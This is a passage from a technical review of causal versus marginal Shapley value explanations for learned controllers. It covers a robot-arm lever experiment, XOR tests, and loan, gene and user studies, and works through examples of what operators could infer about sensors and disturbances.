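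Causal SHAP and the standard both exclude coffee, regardless of whether the full model uses it. Causal SHAP multiplies coffee's share by zero because the learned graph has no path from coffee to cancer, and the standard comes from a model that never receives coffee as an input. KernelSHAP gives coffee a value of 1.95, which suggests that the full model does use it. If so, the zero correctly describes coffee's effect on cancer but not its effect on the model's output. The same procedure applied to a controller could hide an input that the controller responds to.

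The weighting also distorts the shares of genuine causes. In the data, smoking has a coefficient of 2 and stress 1.2. Suppose a linear model uses only these two inputs and both are 2 units above average. The standard gives them 4.0 and 2.4. Causal SHAP, even with the correct strengths, gives them 4.7 and 1.7, because it counts the coefficients twice.

In the second dataset, diet and sleep affect body-mass index, which in turn affects cardiovascular risk. Ng and colleagues scored only diet and sleep, leaving out body-mass index, the one direct cause. The standard was 0.55 for diet and 3.64 for sleep. Causal SHAP gave 0.24 and 2.24, and KernelSHAP gave −0.19 and 0.32. A model without body-mass index has to rely on diet and sleep, so this standard treats their indirect effects as direct.

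They also tried the method on two medical datasets with 31 and 21 features, where the right attribution is unknown. They added features to the model in order of attributed importance and measured how well it classified patients. On the main measure of accuracy, Causal SHAP led the next-best method by less than 0.001 on both datasets, far less than the variation between runs.

### A causal link of zero strength

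Heskes and colleagues tested whether an attribution changes when the data stay the same. They trained neural networks on the exclusive-or (XOR) function, whose output is 1 if two binary inputs differ and 0 if they are equal. The inputs are equal with probability (1 + ε)/2, so ε measures how strongly they depend on each other.

At the state (0, 0) the output is 0, while the average output is (1 − ε)/2. If X₁ causes X₂, the theoretical values are:

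| Method | X₁ | X₂ | Both values at ε = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal and conditional | (ε − 1)/4 | (ε − 1)/4 | −0.25, −0.25 |
| Causal | −1/4 | ε/2 − 1/4 | −0.25, −0.25 |
| Asymmetric | 0 | (ε − 1)/2 | 0, −0.5 |

When ε is 0, the inputs are independent. Knowing one of them leaves the expected output at 0.5, and knowing both lowers it to 0. The input that becomes known second therefore receives the whole −0.5. Symmetric Shapley values average over the two orders, so each input receives −0.25.

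Asymmetric values also give X₁ and X₂ −0.25 each as long as the user declares no arrow. Once the user declares that X₁ causes X₂, only one order remains and X₂ receives the whole attribution. If the user reverses the arrow, X₁ receives it instead. The data are identical in all three cases, since an arrow of zero strength has no effect on them. Symmetric causal values don't jump in this way, but approach the marginal values smoothly as ε shrinks.

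The jump occurs because the two inputs interact. With independent inputs and the arm's additive policy, −0.5q + 2d, each input contributes the same amount whichever comes first, so asymmetric and symmetric values agree. With the policy a = qd at q = 1 and d = 0.8, the symmetric value of each input is 0.4, while the asymmetric values are 0 for the angle and 0.8 for the distance.

For each strength of dependence, Heskes and colleagues trained networks on 100 data points in each of 100 runs. The jump appeared in these networks too. The simulation compares each method with its own theoretical values, so it tests how well those values can be estimated from little data. The case against asymmetric values is based on the principle that a link with no effect should not change an explanation.

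### Errors in the causal graph

The XOR formulas also show how large the errors are when the user assumes the wrong causal direction. If X₁ causes X₂ but the user assumes the reverse, each causal value is wrong by ε/2 and each asymmetric value by (1 − ε)/2. At ε = 0.1, the errors are 0.05 and 0.45. A weaker dependence (smaller ε) therefore reduces the error in causal values but increases it in asymmetric values.

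Heskes and colleagues conclude that symmetric values are much less sensitive than asymmetric values to a misspecified model. In this example, that is true only for ε below 0.5. When the dependence is stronger, the asymmetric values are less sensitive to a reversed causal arrow.

A similar contrast appeared in their model of dementia and mild cognitive impairment, which has seven features with fairly weak dependence. Marginal and causal values were much alike, but asymmetric values gave more weight to APOE4, a genetic risk factor placed early in the causal ordering.

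Of the three recent studies, only Michiels and colleagues report deliberately testing their method with wrong graphs, which they made by removing, reversing and adding arrows. The method became less accurate when arrows were missing or reversed, but extra arrows had almost no effect.

This is probably because the method estimates the strength of each arrow from data. It can give an unnecessary arrow a strength near zero, but it cannot recover an arrow that the graph leaves out. A reversed arrow still gets a substantial strength because the two features remain correlated. Symmetric causal values should behave similarly, since they also depend on fitted responses. In the two-input arm, both a missing and a reversed arrow changed the angle's causal value. Asymmetric values are not robust to extra arrows, as the XOR test shows.

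Michiels and colleagues also tested graphs that omit a common cause of several features. Their method then counts the hidden cause's influence as part of the affected feature's direct effect, which biases the size of the attributions. A hidden cause can also give an unnecessary arrow a strength well above zero. In a controller's log, the previous state is such a cause, so adding arrows as a precaution may do harm.

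## The robot lever experiment

Remman and colleagues calculated marginal and causal Shapley values for the same neural network while it controlled a real robot arm. The experiment shows where the two methods' results differ for a working controller, and the researchers judged the differences by their own understanding of the arm. The experiment cannot measure either method's error, because nobody knows the correct attribution for this network.

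### The arm and its lever

The arm is an OpenMANIPULATOR-X, a small manipulator from Robotis with four joints and a gripper. The base joint stays still during the task because its correct angle follows directly from the lever's position, and leaving the joint out makes training more efficient. The shoulder, elbow and wrist move the gripper within one vertical plane.

The task is to move a lever from a random start angle to a random target angle. Both angles are between −1 and 1 radian, and they differ by more than 0.4 radians (about 23°). The policy's eight inputs are the three joint angles, the gripper opening, the horizontal and vertical distances from the gripper to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles.

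Three of the four outputs move the shoulder, elbow and wrist relative to their present angles. The fourth controls the gripper, which closes if the output is negative and opens otherwise. But an attribution divides the output's numerical value among the features, so a feature can have a large share without affecting what the gripper does. If the average output is −0.2 and the present output is −0.9, the features' shares add up to −0.7, even though the gripper closes at both values.

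*Robotic Lever Manipulation using Hindsight Experience Replay and Shapley Additive Explanations* (Remman and Lekkas, 2021) describes the physical set-up in more detail, for an earlier policy with 20 inputs. A potentiometer measures the lever's angle. The lever and the arm share a wooden plate, so the lever's base stays in the same place in every episode. If the later experiment used the same plate, the three joint angles determined both distances exactly in every recorded state.

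### Training in simulation

Remman and colleagues trained the policy with Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), which trains two networks together. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates how much reward an action will eventually bring, and DDPG adjusts the actor towards actions with high estimates. The policy is deterministic, so each state has only one action to explain.

The agent receives −1 at every step until the lever is within 0.025 radians (1.4°) of the target, where it receives 0. An untrained agent rarely gets that close, so almost all of its steps receive the same −1 and it learns little from them. Hindsight Experience Replay therefore stores extra copies of each step with a different target, an angle that the lever reached later in the same episode. If the target was 0.5 radians but the lever ended at −0.2, some copies have a target of −0.2. The agent reached the target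 in those copies, so it can learn from them how to do so.

Training began in PyBullet, a fast simulator, and continued in Gazebo, a slower one that resembles the real arm more closely. Remman and colleagues refer to the earlier experiment for details and say the main difference is that the new one uses fewer inputs. The earlier policy trained for 1,500 episodes in PyBullet and 300 in Gazebo. In half of the training episodes, the gripper started in position to grasp the lever. The agent did not train on the real arm.

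The simulators also moved the lever's base to a new random position for each episode, so the network encountered levers in different places during training. Marginal sampling creates mixed rows whose angles and distances imply a lever in the wrong place. These rows are impossible on the wooden plate, but training partly shaped the network's responses to the mildly inconsistent ones. Neither paper gives the range over which the base moved, and the most inconsistent rows probably fall outside it.

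Remman and Lekkas tested the earlier policy on the real arm in five episodes and found that it did about as well as in simulation in most of them. It pushed the lever too far in three episodes, and in one of these it then grasped the lever's base by mistake. Remman and colleagues give no success rate for the policy with eight inputs.

### Fifteen episodes and three moments

The trained policy ran 15 episodes on the real arm, each with a random start and target. Remman and colleagues selected three moments to explain:

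- Pushing (episode 1): the arm pushes the lever towards the target with its gripper closed.
- Grasping (episode 3): the gripper takes hold of the lever.
- Pulling (episode 3): shortly afterwards, the arm pulls the lever towards the target.

They used the episodes that don't contain these events as background data. Their sentence about the selection is garbled, but if the events come from episodes 1 and 3, the background data come from the remaining 13.

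Eight features and four outputs give 32 Shapley values for each moment, so the comparison across three moments consists of 96 pairs of values. Remman and colleagues do not report repeating the calculations with new samples, which would show how much of each difference is due to sampling error.

### The causal ordering

For the causal values, they arranged the features in four groups:

1. the target angle
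2. the three joint angles
3. the gripper opening and the two distances
4. the lever's present angle

Within the groups they declared mutual influence and no hidden common causes. Setting a feature can therefore shift the expected values of all unknown features in its own group and in later groups. Many of these assumed effects do not exist in the arm at a single instant:

| Assumed effect | Does it exist at a single instant? |
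|---|---|
| Target angle on all other features | No |
| Joint angles on one another | No, the arm can move each joint separately |
| Joint angles on gripper opening | No |
| Joint angles on distances | Yes, through the arm's geometry |
| Gripper opening on distances, and the reverse | No |
| Joint angles on lever angle | Only while the arm is touching the lever |

Remman and colleagues acknowledge two of the false effects, those of the target on the other features and those of the joints on the gripper, and attribute both to the software. Every feature must have a place in the software's ordering, and two features cannot affect a third without affecting each other. They put the target first so that the other features' effects would not pass through it, and assumed the algorithm would find that the target had almost no influence on the rest. For future versions, they suggest letting users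 declare a feature independent or set particular links to zero.

The existing software offered a partial solution. In a group with a hidden common cause, setting one member leaves the others unchanged. The target, the joint angles and the gripper opening could have formed one such group, followed by the distances and then the lever angle. This would have removed the false effects of the joints on one another and on the gripper. The target and the gripper opening could still have affected the distances, but the joint angles already determine those, so the estimated effects should have been small. The target's effect on the lever angle would have been the main false effect left.

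*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) points out that causal Shapley values use a partial ordering to avoid dealing with hidden common causes. Its own approach, do-SHAP, uses a full causal graph, so an engineer could leave out the arrows from the target to the arm but would have to decide on every other arrow.

### Pushing, grasping and pulling

KernelSHAP with its usual marginal sampling provided the marginal values. This is how the two sets of values compare in size:

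| Feature | Pushing | Grasping | Pulling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angles | Larger under causal | Generally larger under causal | Larger under causal |
| Distances | Larger under marginal | Generally larger under marginal | Larger under marginal |
| Lever angle | Slightly larger under marginal | Larger under marginal, smallest of all features under causal | No comparison given |
| Target angle | Similar | Similar | Similar |

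In the pushing event, all but one of the features have negative values for the gripper output under both methods, so they lower it towards "close". For the shoulder, elbow and wrist movements, the gripper opening has the smallest share under both methods, which makes sense for an arm that is pushing with a closed gripper. The lever's current angle is among the features with the largest values under both methods.

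In the grasping event, the gripper opening no longer has the smallest share. Remman and colleagues presume that the agent intends to pull the lever and that the gripper opening shows whether the agent still has to grasp it. The joint angles again have larger causal than marginal values overall, but the elbow angle has about the same values under both methods for all four outputs, and the wrist angle has a larger marginal than causal value for the wrist movement.

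The wrist result could have the same cause as the zero for the joint angle in the two-input arm, where a direct and an indirect effect cancelled. If a larger wrist angle lowers the wrist movement directly but raises it through the distances, the two effects partly cancel in the causal value, which can then be smaller than the marginal value. Splitting the causal values into direct and indirect parts would show whether this happened, but Remman and colleagues discuss only the totals.

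The difference is clearest in the pulling event. For the shoulder movement, the elbow movement and the gripper, the two distances account for more than half of the total magnitude of the marginal values, compared with a quarter if all eight features had equal shares.

Total magnitude ignores signs, so two large shares both count in full even when they largely cancel, like the −10 and 11.5 in the earlier comparison of four arm policies. In the lever task, the horizontal and vertical distances could likewise have large shares even if together they moved the action only slightly from its average.

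### Why the joints gain credit

Much of the shift in credit from distances to joints comes from the causal ordering, regardless of what the network does. The same shift occurs in a simpler linear policy that takes three joint angles and one distance as inputs but uses only the distance. Marginal Shapley values give the joints no credit. When the joints are placed before the distance in the causal ordering, however, causal Shapley values credit each joint for its effect on the distance in half of the orders in which inputs can be added, as they did for the angle in the two-input policy that ignored it. If the joints vary independently and the distance is a weighted sum of their angles, the three joints together receive half of the credit.

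We should therefore expect larger causal values for the joints from almost any policy that relies on the distances, so these values do not show that the network uses the joint angles.

Conditional Shapley values would have been a useful third method because they too would give the joints credit in the four-input example, but they need no causal ordering. Without them, we cannot tell how much of the joints' gain in the lever task comes from causal knowledge and how much from accounting for the correlation between joints and distances. Another easy check would have been to repeat the causal calculation with the distances before the joints. If the joints then lost their advantage, that advantage would be due to the ordering.

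### The lever angle in the grasp

In the grasping event, the lever's present angle has the smallest causal values overall. Remman and colleagues call this "curious", because the arm needs to know where the lever is in order to grasp it. They suspect that features earlier in the ordering received some of the lever angle's credit. (They also write that KernelSHAP "assigns the most importance to this feature". In context, this probably means more importance than causal values assign, and not more than any other feature has.)

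The geometry of a grasp supports this explanation. When the gripper is on the lever, the line from the lever's base to the gripper runs along the lever, so the two distances determine the lever's angle. Causal sampling compares the actual lever angle with the angle expected from the features already known. It uses the overall average only when the lever angle comes first, which happens in one order out of eight. In the other orders, the lever angle gets little credit if the known features predict it well.

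At the moment of the grasp, though, the arm's pose matches the lever because the policy used the lever's angle to steer the gripper there, not because the arm has moved the lever. Before contact, the lever angle influences the pose through the policy's earlier actions, but the ordering treats the angle as an effect of the pose. This is an instance of the problem of feedback over time, and here it takes credit away from the lever angle, which guided the arm.

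During pushing and pulling, the arm moves the lever, so the lever angle belongs after the joints in the causal ordering. No single ordering is right for the whole task. For the grasp alone, the lever angle could go in the same confounded group as the target and the joints, and it would keep the full credit for its direct effect. The distribution fitted to the background data would still mix states from before and after contact.

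### Agreement with intuition

Remman and colleagues conclude that including indirect effects and domain knowledge can make explanations agree better with human intuition. They kept this claim in the version accepted for the 2022 American Control Conference, but replaced "domain knowledge" with "application knowledge" in the abstract.

Intuitively, the joint angles should be important, because three of the four outputs move the joints and it is hard to control something without knowing where it is. The joint angles also give the gripper's orientation, which the distances do not.

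Remman and Lekkas already had this expectation in the experiment with 20 inputs. They explained that policy with DeepSHAP, again assuming independent inputs. The present and target lever angles had the largest values, the horizontal and vertical distances were important, and the joint angles contributed very little. They called this last result surprising and suspected that correlations between the inputs had made the values less accurate. So they did not invent the expectation to fit the causal results. But the later experiment used an ordering that raises the joints' share for almost any policy that relies on the distances, so the agreement is much less impressive.

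The small marginal values for the joints may also describe the network correctly. In simulation, the lever's base moved between episodes. Of the policy's eight inputs, only the distances indicated where it was, so the network had to rely on them. On the real plate, the base never moved, so the joint angles already determined the distances, but the network was no longer learning by then.

The experiment with 20 inputs has a more extreme case of this mismatch between training and background data. One input, the position of the lever's base, varied in simulation but was constant on the real arm. If a feature has the same value in every background state and in the state being explained, replacing it changes nothing, so its Shapley value is zero even if the network depends on it heavily.

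Remman and colleagues expected the lever angle to be highly important for the grasp, but the causal values ranked it last. The marginal values agree better with their intuition on this feature, which counts against the claim.

The evidence is also limited to one trained network at three moments, two of them from the same episode. No operators or other users judged the explanations. Remman and colleagues consider the explanations most useful to data scientists, model developers and others experienced in data analysis, and expect that non-experts would need them in another form. They mention one possibility, counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have had to be different for the outcome to change.

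The simulators could have provided a more independent standard. One could turn a single joint, let the distances change with it, and record how the action changes. This would measure the joint's full effect, not its causal Shapley value, but it would show whether the indirect effects estimated from the log have the right sign and a plausible size.

### Is the target causally unconnected?

Remman and colleagues are right that the target has no effect on the other features at any single instant, because entering a new target does not move the arm or the lever until the policy responds. But causal sampling estimates effects from the background data, where the target and the lever angle are related for reasons other than such an effect.

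One reason is the rule that start and target must differ by more than 0.4 radians. If the target is near one end of the range, the start is more likely to be near the other. Suppose the program draws both angles uniformly between −1 and 1 and draws both again whenever they are too close. The remaining pairs fill two triangles in a square, and integrating over them gives:

- a variance of 0.36 for each angle, or a standard deviation of 0.6 radians
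- a covariance of −11/75, or about −0.147
- a correlation of −11/27, or about −0.41

If the program keeps the target and redraws only the start, the correlation is about −0.40, so this detail hardly matters.

The other reason is that the policy moves the lever to the target. At the end of a successful episode the two angles are nearly equal, so a correlation that starts at −0.41 ends close to +1. Let p be the fraction of the way from start to target that the lever has covered, averaged over all recorded steps. If progress does not depend on the particular angles, a linear fit to the log changes the expected lever angle by

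−0.41(1 − p) + p

for each radian of target angle. This is zero when p is about 0.29.

To see how much this could matter, take a policy whose action is simply the target angle minus the lever angle. Let the target be 0.6 radians, and suppose that no other feature carries information about the lever. The target's marginal value is 0.60. This is also its correct causal value, since setting the target does not move the lever. The causal values estimated from three different logs would be:

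| Background data | Expected lever angle at this target | Causal value of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first step of each episode | −0.24 | 0.72 |
| Half approaching the lever, half moving it | −0.03 | 0.62 |
| A third approaching, a third moving, a third holding it at the target | +0.18 | 0.51 |

The indirect part is minus half the change in the expected lever angle, because the target becomes known before the lever in half of the orders. The error ranges from −15% to +20% depending on the recording, and it is close to zero when the two relations cancel.

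Remman and colleagues found that the target has about the same Shapley values under both methods for every action in all three events. They conclude that the algorithm found the target to have only a direct effect. The result suggests that the forced placement did little harm to the target's own attribution in this experiment. It is weaker evidence that the target was unrelated to the other features in the log. It cannot show that the algorithm detected a missing cause, because the algorithm only fits correlations and assigns them the direction the user specified.

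Similar values could also have arisen by chance. Grasping and pulling in the same episode share a target, so the experiment tested only two target angles. If both were near the average, the indirect effects would be small even with a strong correlation. The 13 episodes also contain only 13 pairs of start and target. With a true correlation of −0.41, the correlation in a sample of that size could easily be anywhere from about −0.8 to +0.2.

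### Other controllers

No published study appears to have replicated the lever experiment or otherwise directly compared marginal and causal Shapley values on a controller. The closest studies each include only one of the two.

In *Using Shapley Additive Explanations to Explain a Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Remman and Lekkas applied SHAP to a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that navigates with a laser distance sensor. They show the SHAP values by colouring the laser readings. The abstract mentions no causal values. Comparing causal and marginal values might reveal little for laser readings, because neighbouring beams give similar distances when they hit the same wall, which is a hidden common cause. If all the readings form one group with a hidden common cause, causal and marginal values are equal.

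*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* compares causal explanations of an agent's actions with ones based on Shapley values. Its causal method, MeanRESP, uses a structural causal model (a set of equations that give each variable in terms of its causes) to measure how responsible a variable is for an action. Its results could therefore differ from Shapley values because of the scoring rule as well as the causal model. The crop-watering method of Wang and colleagues is also causal but does not use Shapley values.

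Studies that apply Shapley values to policies have mostly chosen between marginal and conditional sampling. Qian and colleagues use conditional values, as do Beechey and colleagues, who say their framework would be straightforward to adapt to marginal sampling. For tasks as small as their examples, where one can list every state, a causal version would need only one addition, the distribution of the remaining features after an intervention. One could then calculate marginal, conditional and causal values exactly for the same policy, without the sampling and fitting errors that complicate the lever results.

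## What an operator would conclude

Nobody appears to have tested whether a robot's operators would act differently if they were given causal values instead of marginal ones. The nearest evidence comes from models that predict bicycle rentals, loan defaults and drug responses. We can work out some of the consequences for a controller with the two-input arm, where the effect of every change is known.

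### Two days at 13 degrees

In Heskes and colleagues' bicycle model, the causal Shapley values differed between a cool day in October and a warm one in December, while the marginal values were nearly the same for both.

Heskes and colleagues plot these values without printing them, but an invented example shows how much the explanations can differ. Suppose a model uses only the temperature and adds 100 rentals for each degree. The average temperature is 15 °C over the year, 16 °C in early October and 7 °C in early December. On either date, the model predicts 200 fewer rentals than average for a day at 13 °C:

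| | October: season | October: temperature | December: season | December: temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | −200 | 0 | −200 |
| Causal | +50 | −250 | −400 | +200 |
| Asymmetric causal | +100 | −300 | −800 | +600 |

In early December, a temperature of 13 °C lowers the prediction according to marginal values and raises it according to causal ones. Both are right, because 13 °C is colder than the average for the year but warmer than the average for early December.

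The difference matters to a manager deciding whether to take bicycles in for repair the following week. Unlike the marginal values, the causal values show that demand depends on a warm spell. But the manager also needs to know how far demand will fall when the weather returns to normal. The asymmetric value correctly gives a drop of 600 rentals, but the symmetric value does not. Running the model once at 7 °C gives the same answer without any attribution.

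### Loans and genes

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compared marginal and conditional values on two practical tasks and found that each did better on one. It did not test causal values.

The first task was to advise people who had been refused a loan. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict whether a borrower would default. They ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional Shapley value, set up to 10 of them to their means, one after another, and recorded the predicted log odds of default (the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment). Following the marginal ranking reduced the log odds far more than following the conditional one. The paper plots the reductions but does not state their size.

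This result follows because the log odds in a logistic regression are a weighted sum of the features. Setting a feature to its mean lowers the log odds by exactly that feature's marginal value, so no other ranking can lower them more at any step than ranking by marginal value. Conditional values also credit features that merely correlate with influential ones, and setting those features to their means lowers the log odds little.

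However, the experiment changed the numbers in the application, not the applicant's circumstances. Paying off a debt may change several entries at once, and an applicant cannot change their age to the mean.

The same advice can fail on the arm. At an angle of 1 and a distance of 0.8, the policy −0.5q + 2d gives an action of 1.1, and the operator wants a smaller one. The angle's marginal value is −0.5, which suggests that the angle is already lowering the action. Overwriting the angle's reading with its average of 0 would raise the action to 1.6. But turning the joint itself back to 0 also reduces the distance from 0.8 to 0.3, and the action falls to 0.6. An operator who followed the marginal value would not turn the joint, even though doing so gives the smaller action they want.

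The second task was to find the genes that determine how a cancer responds to a drug. Chen and colleagues used real measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise, so they knew which genes affected it. They fitted a Lasso model, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values.

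A random ranking would place about 4 of the 40 true genes among the first 100. Both kinds of Shapley value did better than chance, and the conditional ranking recovered more true genes than the marginal one, though the paper again shows only curves, without exact numbers. The conditional ranking probably did better because Lasso tends to keep one gene from a group of correlated genes, and it may keep the wrong one. Conditional values return some of the credit to a dropped gene, which gets none from marginal values.

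Rozenfeld's objection to conditional values applies here, because these values also give credit to genes that merely correlate with a true cause. This may be acceptable when the ranking only selects candidates for laboratory tests, since the tests can eliminate those that are not causes.

Chen and colleagues also found a faster solution. They replaced Lasso with Elastic Net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated features, and used marginal values. This worked about as well. Fitting it took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional values took six hours on a laptop.

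A controller is usually more comparable to the loan task than to the gene task. Researchers use the gene model to discover a biological mechanism, so it helps to credit genes that the model omits. A trained policy is itself the mechanism that chooses the action, so crediting inputs it ignores is rarely useful to an operator.

### A false reading and a real movement

If the arm's joint sensor reads 0.2 too high, the distance reading stays the same, so the action changes by −0.5 × 0.2 = −0.1. If the joint really turns by 0.2, the distance also grows by 0.1 on average, and the action changes by −0.1 + 2 × 0.1 = +0.1. The angle input changes by the same amount in both cases, but the action moves in opposite directions.

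An operator might try to predict these changes from the attributions. For a linear policy, the natural way is to divide a feature's value by its distance from the average and multiply by 0.2. In the state with q = 1 and d = 0.8, this gives:

| Event | Actual change in action | Marginal | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle reads 0.2 too high | −0.10 | −0.10 | +0.02 | 0 | +0.10 |
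| Joint turns by 0.2 | +0.10 | −0.10 | +0.02 | 0 | +0.10 |
| Distance reads 0.2 too high, or the lever slides 0.2 away | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.28 | +0.15 |

Marginal values correctly predict the effect of a false reading for both inputs. They also predict the effect of sliding the lever, because the distance does not affect the joint. Asymmetric causal values predict the effect of turning the joint but greatly underestimate the effect of a change in distance.

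The angle's symmetric causal value is zero because it averages two cases: +0.5 when the distance is free to follow the joint, and −0.5 when the distance is already fixed. The first case corresponds to a real movement and the second to a false reading, but no event on the arm corresponds to the average. An operator who took the zero to mean that the action does not depend on the angle would be wrong in both cases.

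The direct part of the causal value, −0.5, predicts the effect of the false reading, but an operator needs the full effect, +0.5, to predict the effect of the real movement. A display that showed both numbers would be more useful for both purposes than one that showed the symmetric total.

Even the marginal value gives the right prediction only because the policy is linear. If the action were q², with q standardized as before, the average action would be 1, so the angle's marginal value at q = 1 would be zero. But a reading of 1.2 instead of 1 would raise the action from 1 to 1.44. A small marginal value therefore does not show that a controller tolerates a faulty sensor.

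### Diagnosing a faulty sensor

*Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025), which explains a controller for industrial compressed air, recommends SHAP plots of single decisions for debugging and for checking unusual cases. Such a plot can show which reading the controller is responding to, but not whether that reading is correct, because every attribution is calculated from the readings as given.

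To find a false reading, an engineer has to compare it with something else. For example, suppose the earlier arm, with its three 10 cm links, is fully extended towards a fixed lever. If the shoulder sensor reads 5° too high while the distance sensors are correct, the lever's position calculated from the readings is 2.6 cm too high. A program can check for this error at every step without running the network. Once the check has found a fault, the marginal value helps the engineer judge how much it matters, although running the network with the corrected reading is more exact.

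The check requires separate distance sensors. If software calculates the distance from the joint sensors, an error in the angle also affects the distance. On the two-input arm, an angle reading that is 0.2 too high would make the calculated distance 0.1 too large, and the action would change by +0.1, as if the joint had moved. The marginal value would have the wrong sign for this fault. An engineer therefore needs to know how the inputs reach the network before choosing an attribution for sensor faults.

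Feedback can also hide a fault from anyone who looks only at actions. The arm with the moving lever uses the policy −0.5q − d and adds each action to its angle. If its angle sensor starts to read 0.2 too high, the first action is 0.1 too low and the joint ends up 0.1 below where it should be. From the next step on, the angle reading is only 0.1 higher than normal, and the smaller actual angle makes the distance 0.05 smaller. These differences change the action by −0.05 and +0.05, which cancel, so the actions return to normal while the joint stays 0.1 too low. The policy corrects a real push of 0.2 in one step. Recording where the arm goes would distinguish the sensor fault from the push, but the attributions of later actions would show only two small shifts in opposite directions.

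### Removing an input

An engineer may want to drop a sensor to save money or simplify the controller. One way is to keep the network and feed it the sensor's average reading. For the original arm, replacing the angle this way causes a root-mean-square error of 0.50 in the action over all states, and replacing the distance causes an error of 2.00. In a linear policy, these errors equal the root-mean-square sizes of the two marginal values, so marginal values are a good measure of how much dropping a sensor this way would change the action.

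The other way is to train a new network without the input. The new network can use the remaining input to partly make up for the missing one. The best imitation of the arm's policy that uses only the distance d is 1.75d, with a typical error of 0.43, and the best one that uses only the angle q is 0.5q, with a typical error of 1.73.

An input's share in the action and the controller's need for that input differ most when another input duplicates it. If the standardized distance always equals the angle, a new network given only one of them can choose exactly the same actions. Yet for the policy −0.5q + 2d, marginal, conditional and symmetric causal Shapley values all credit both inputs. A large share in the action therefore does not show that the controller needs that sensor.

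Causal and conditional values can also make an input look important when the model does not use it. Chen and colleagues show this for conditional values with health records of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They calculated conditional values for these four features and for body-mass index, which the model did not receive. Body-mass index still got a share of the credit because it correlates with the other features, and their shares fell. Chen and colleagues suggest using this property to look for hidden bias, for example when a model has no access to a sensitive feature but relies on others that correlate with it. The same property can cause errors when someone is deciding which sensors to remove.

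An input with small causal values may still be necessary. During the grasp in the lever experiment, the lever's present angle had the smallest causal values, although the arm presumably needs it to find the lever. The reliable way to test whether an input is necessary is to train a second controller without it and compare how well the two controllers do the task. This takes a full training run for each input tested, so marginal values can help to decide which inputs to try first. Imitation error cannot replace the test, because a controller trained from scratch may find a different way to do the task.

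### Predicting the response to a disturbance

The operator wants to know how the controller will react if someone pushes the arm or slides the lever. For a push on the joint, the answer is again the full effect of the angle, which neither marginal nor symmetric causal Shapley values give.

An estimate of the full effect is accurate only if the causal information behind it is accurate, and a poor estimate of the indirect effect can be worse than leaving it out. With the moving lever, turning the joint by 0.2 changes the next action by −0.2. An engineer who estimates the indirect effect from a log of normal operation would predict a change of −0.04, because larger angles occur with smaller distances in that log. Marginal values ignore the indirect effect and give −0.1, which is closer to the actual change.

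A simulator gives a better answer. The engineer turns the joint by 0.2, lets the physics determine the distance, and records the action. The simulation can also run for several more steps to show whether the arm returns to its place, oscillates or hits something, which no attribution of a single action can show. A simulator can model friction or contact inaccurately, so a small push on the real arm is a useful check where it is safe.

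### Finding the origin of an unusual action

Suppose the original arm suddenly makes a movement of 4.0, more than twice the standard deviation of 1.8. The angle is 2 and the distance is 2.5. The attributions are:

| Method | Angle | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | −1.0 | 5.0 |
| Conditional | 0.3 | 3.7 |
| Causal | 0 | 4.0 |
| Asymmetric causal | 1.0 | 3.0 |

All four methods identify the distance as a reason for the large movement, but they differ on whether the joint's position also contributed. At an angle of 2, the distance would normally be 1.0, so the joint accounts for 1.0 of the distance and the lever's unusual position for the other 1.5. The asymmetric values reflect this division. They are the best of the four for tracing the action to its origin if the causal ordering is right.

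Describing the state differently gives the same result. Let ℓ be the lever's own displacement, which is the distance minus half the angle. The policy then becomes 0.5q + 2ℓ. If the joint and the lever move independently, marginal, conditional and causal values all give 1.0 to the joint and 3.0 to the lever. Chen and colleagues propose rewriting models in terms of independent factors because this removes the conflict between the methods. For a controller, this is only a partial solution, because the new description no longer shows how strongly the network relies on its distance sensor, and feedback can make the joint and the lever depend on each other in the log.

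The readings would also be the same if the lever were in its usual place and the distance sensor read 1.5 too high. The attributions would then wrongly point to the lever instead of the faulty sensor. Even with correct readings, the attributions cover only the present state, not how the joint reached an angle of 2. To find out, an engineer can return the simulator to an earlier moment, change one suspected cause and run the episode again. If the large movement disappears, that cause was necessary for it under the simulated conditions.

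### Studies with users

No known user study compares causal with marginal Shapley values, for controllers or for other models. The closest large study covers marginal and conditional values. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) asked 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts, to judge cases as "risk" or "no risk". The participants completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets on subjects such as credit, maternal health and card fraud.

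For each case, participants saw a model's risk score. They also saw either no explanation or a bar chart of the four largest Shapley values, calculated in one of eight ways. They did not know which version they were looking at. After each decision, they rated their confidence and said whether the explanation was clear. The results for three of the eight versions, as odds ratios with standard errors, were:

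| Shapley values | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.76 ± 0.14 | 1.11 ± 0.14 | 1.18 ± 0.14 |
| Marginal, with each unknown feature drawn separately | 1.19 ± 0.23 | 1.20 ± 0.16 | 1.52 ± 0.19 |
| Conditional | 0.99 ± 0.19 | 1.58 ± 0.20 | 1.23 ± 0.14 |

A ratio of 1 means no difference from seeing no explanation for accuracy and confidence, and an average rating for clarity. None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy, but several, including the conditional one, made participants more confident. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, in which people rely on a system more than its performance justifies. The accuracy estimates are imprecise, though, and those for marginal values are compatible with anything from a substantial loss to a slight gain.

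The study left out causal values because they require strong causal assumptions and too much computation for systems that must respond within milliseconds. We therefore do not know whether causal values would also raise confidence without improving decisions. Heskes and colleagues themselves warn that automated explanations can make people overestimate how well they understand a system.

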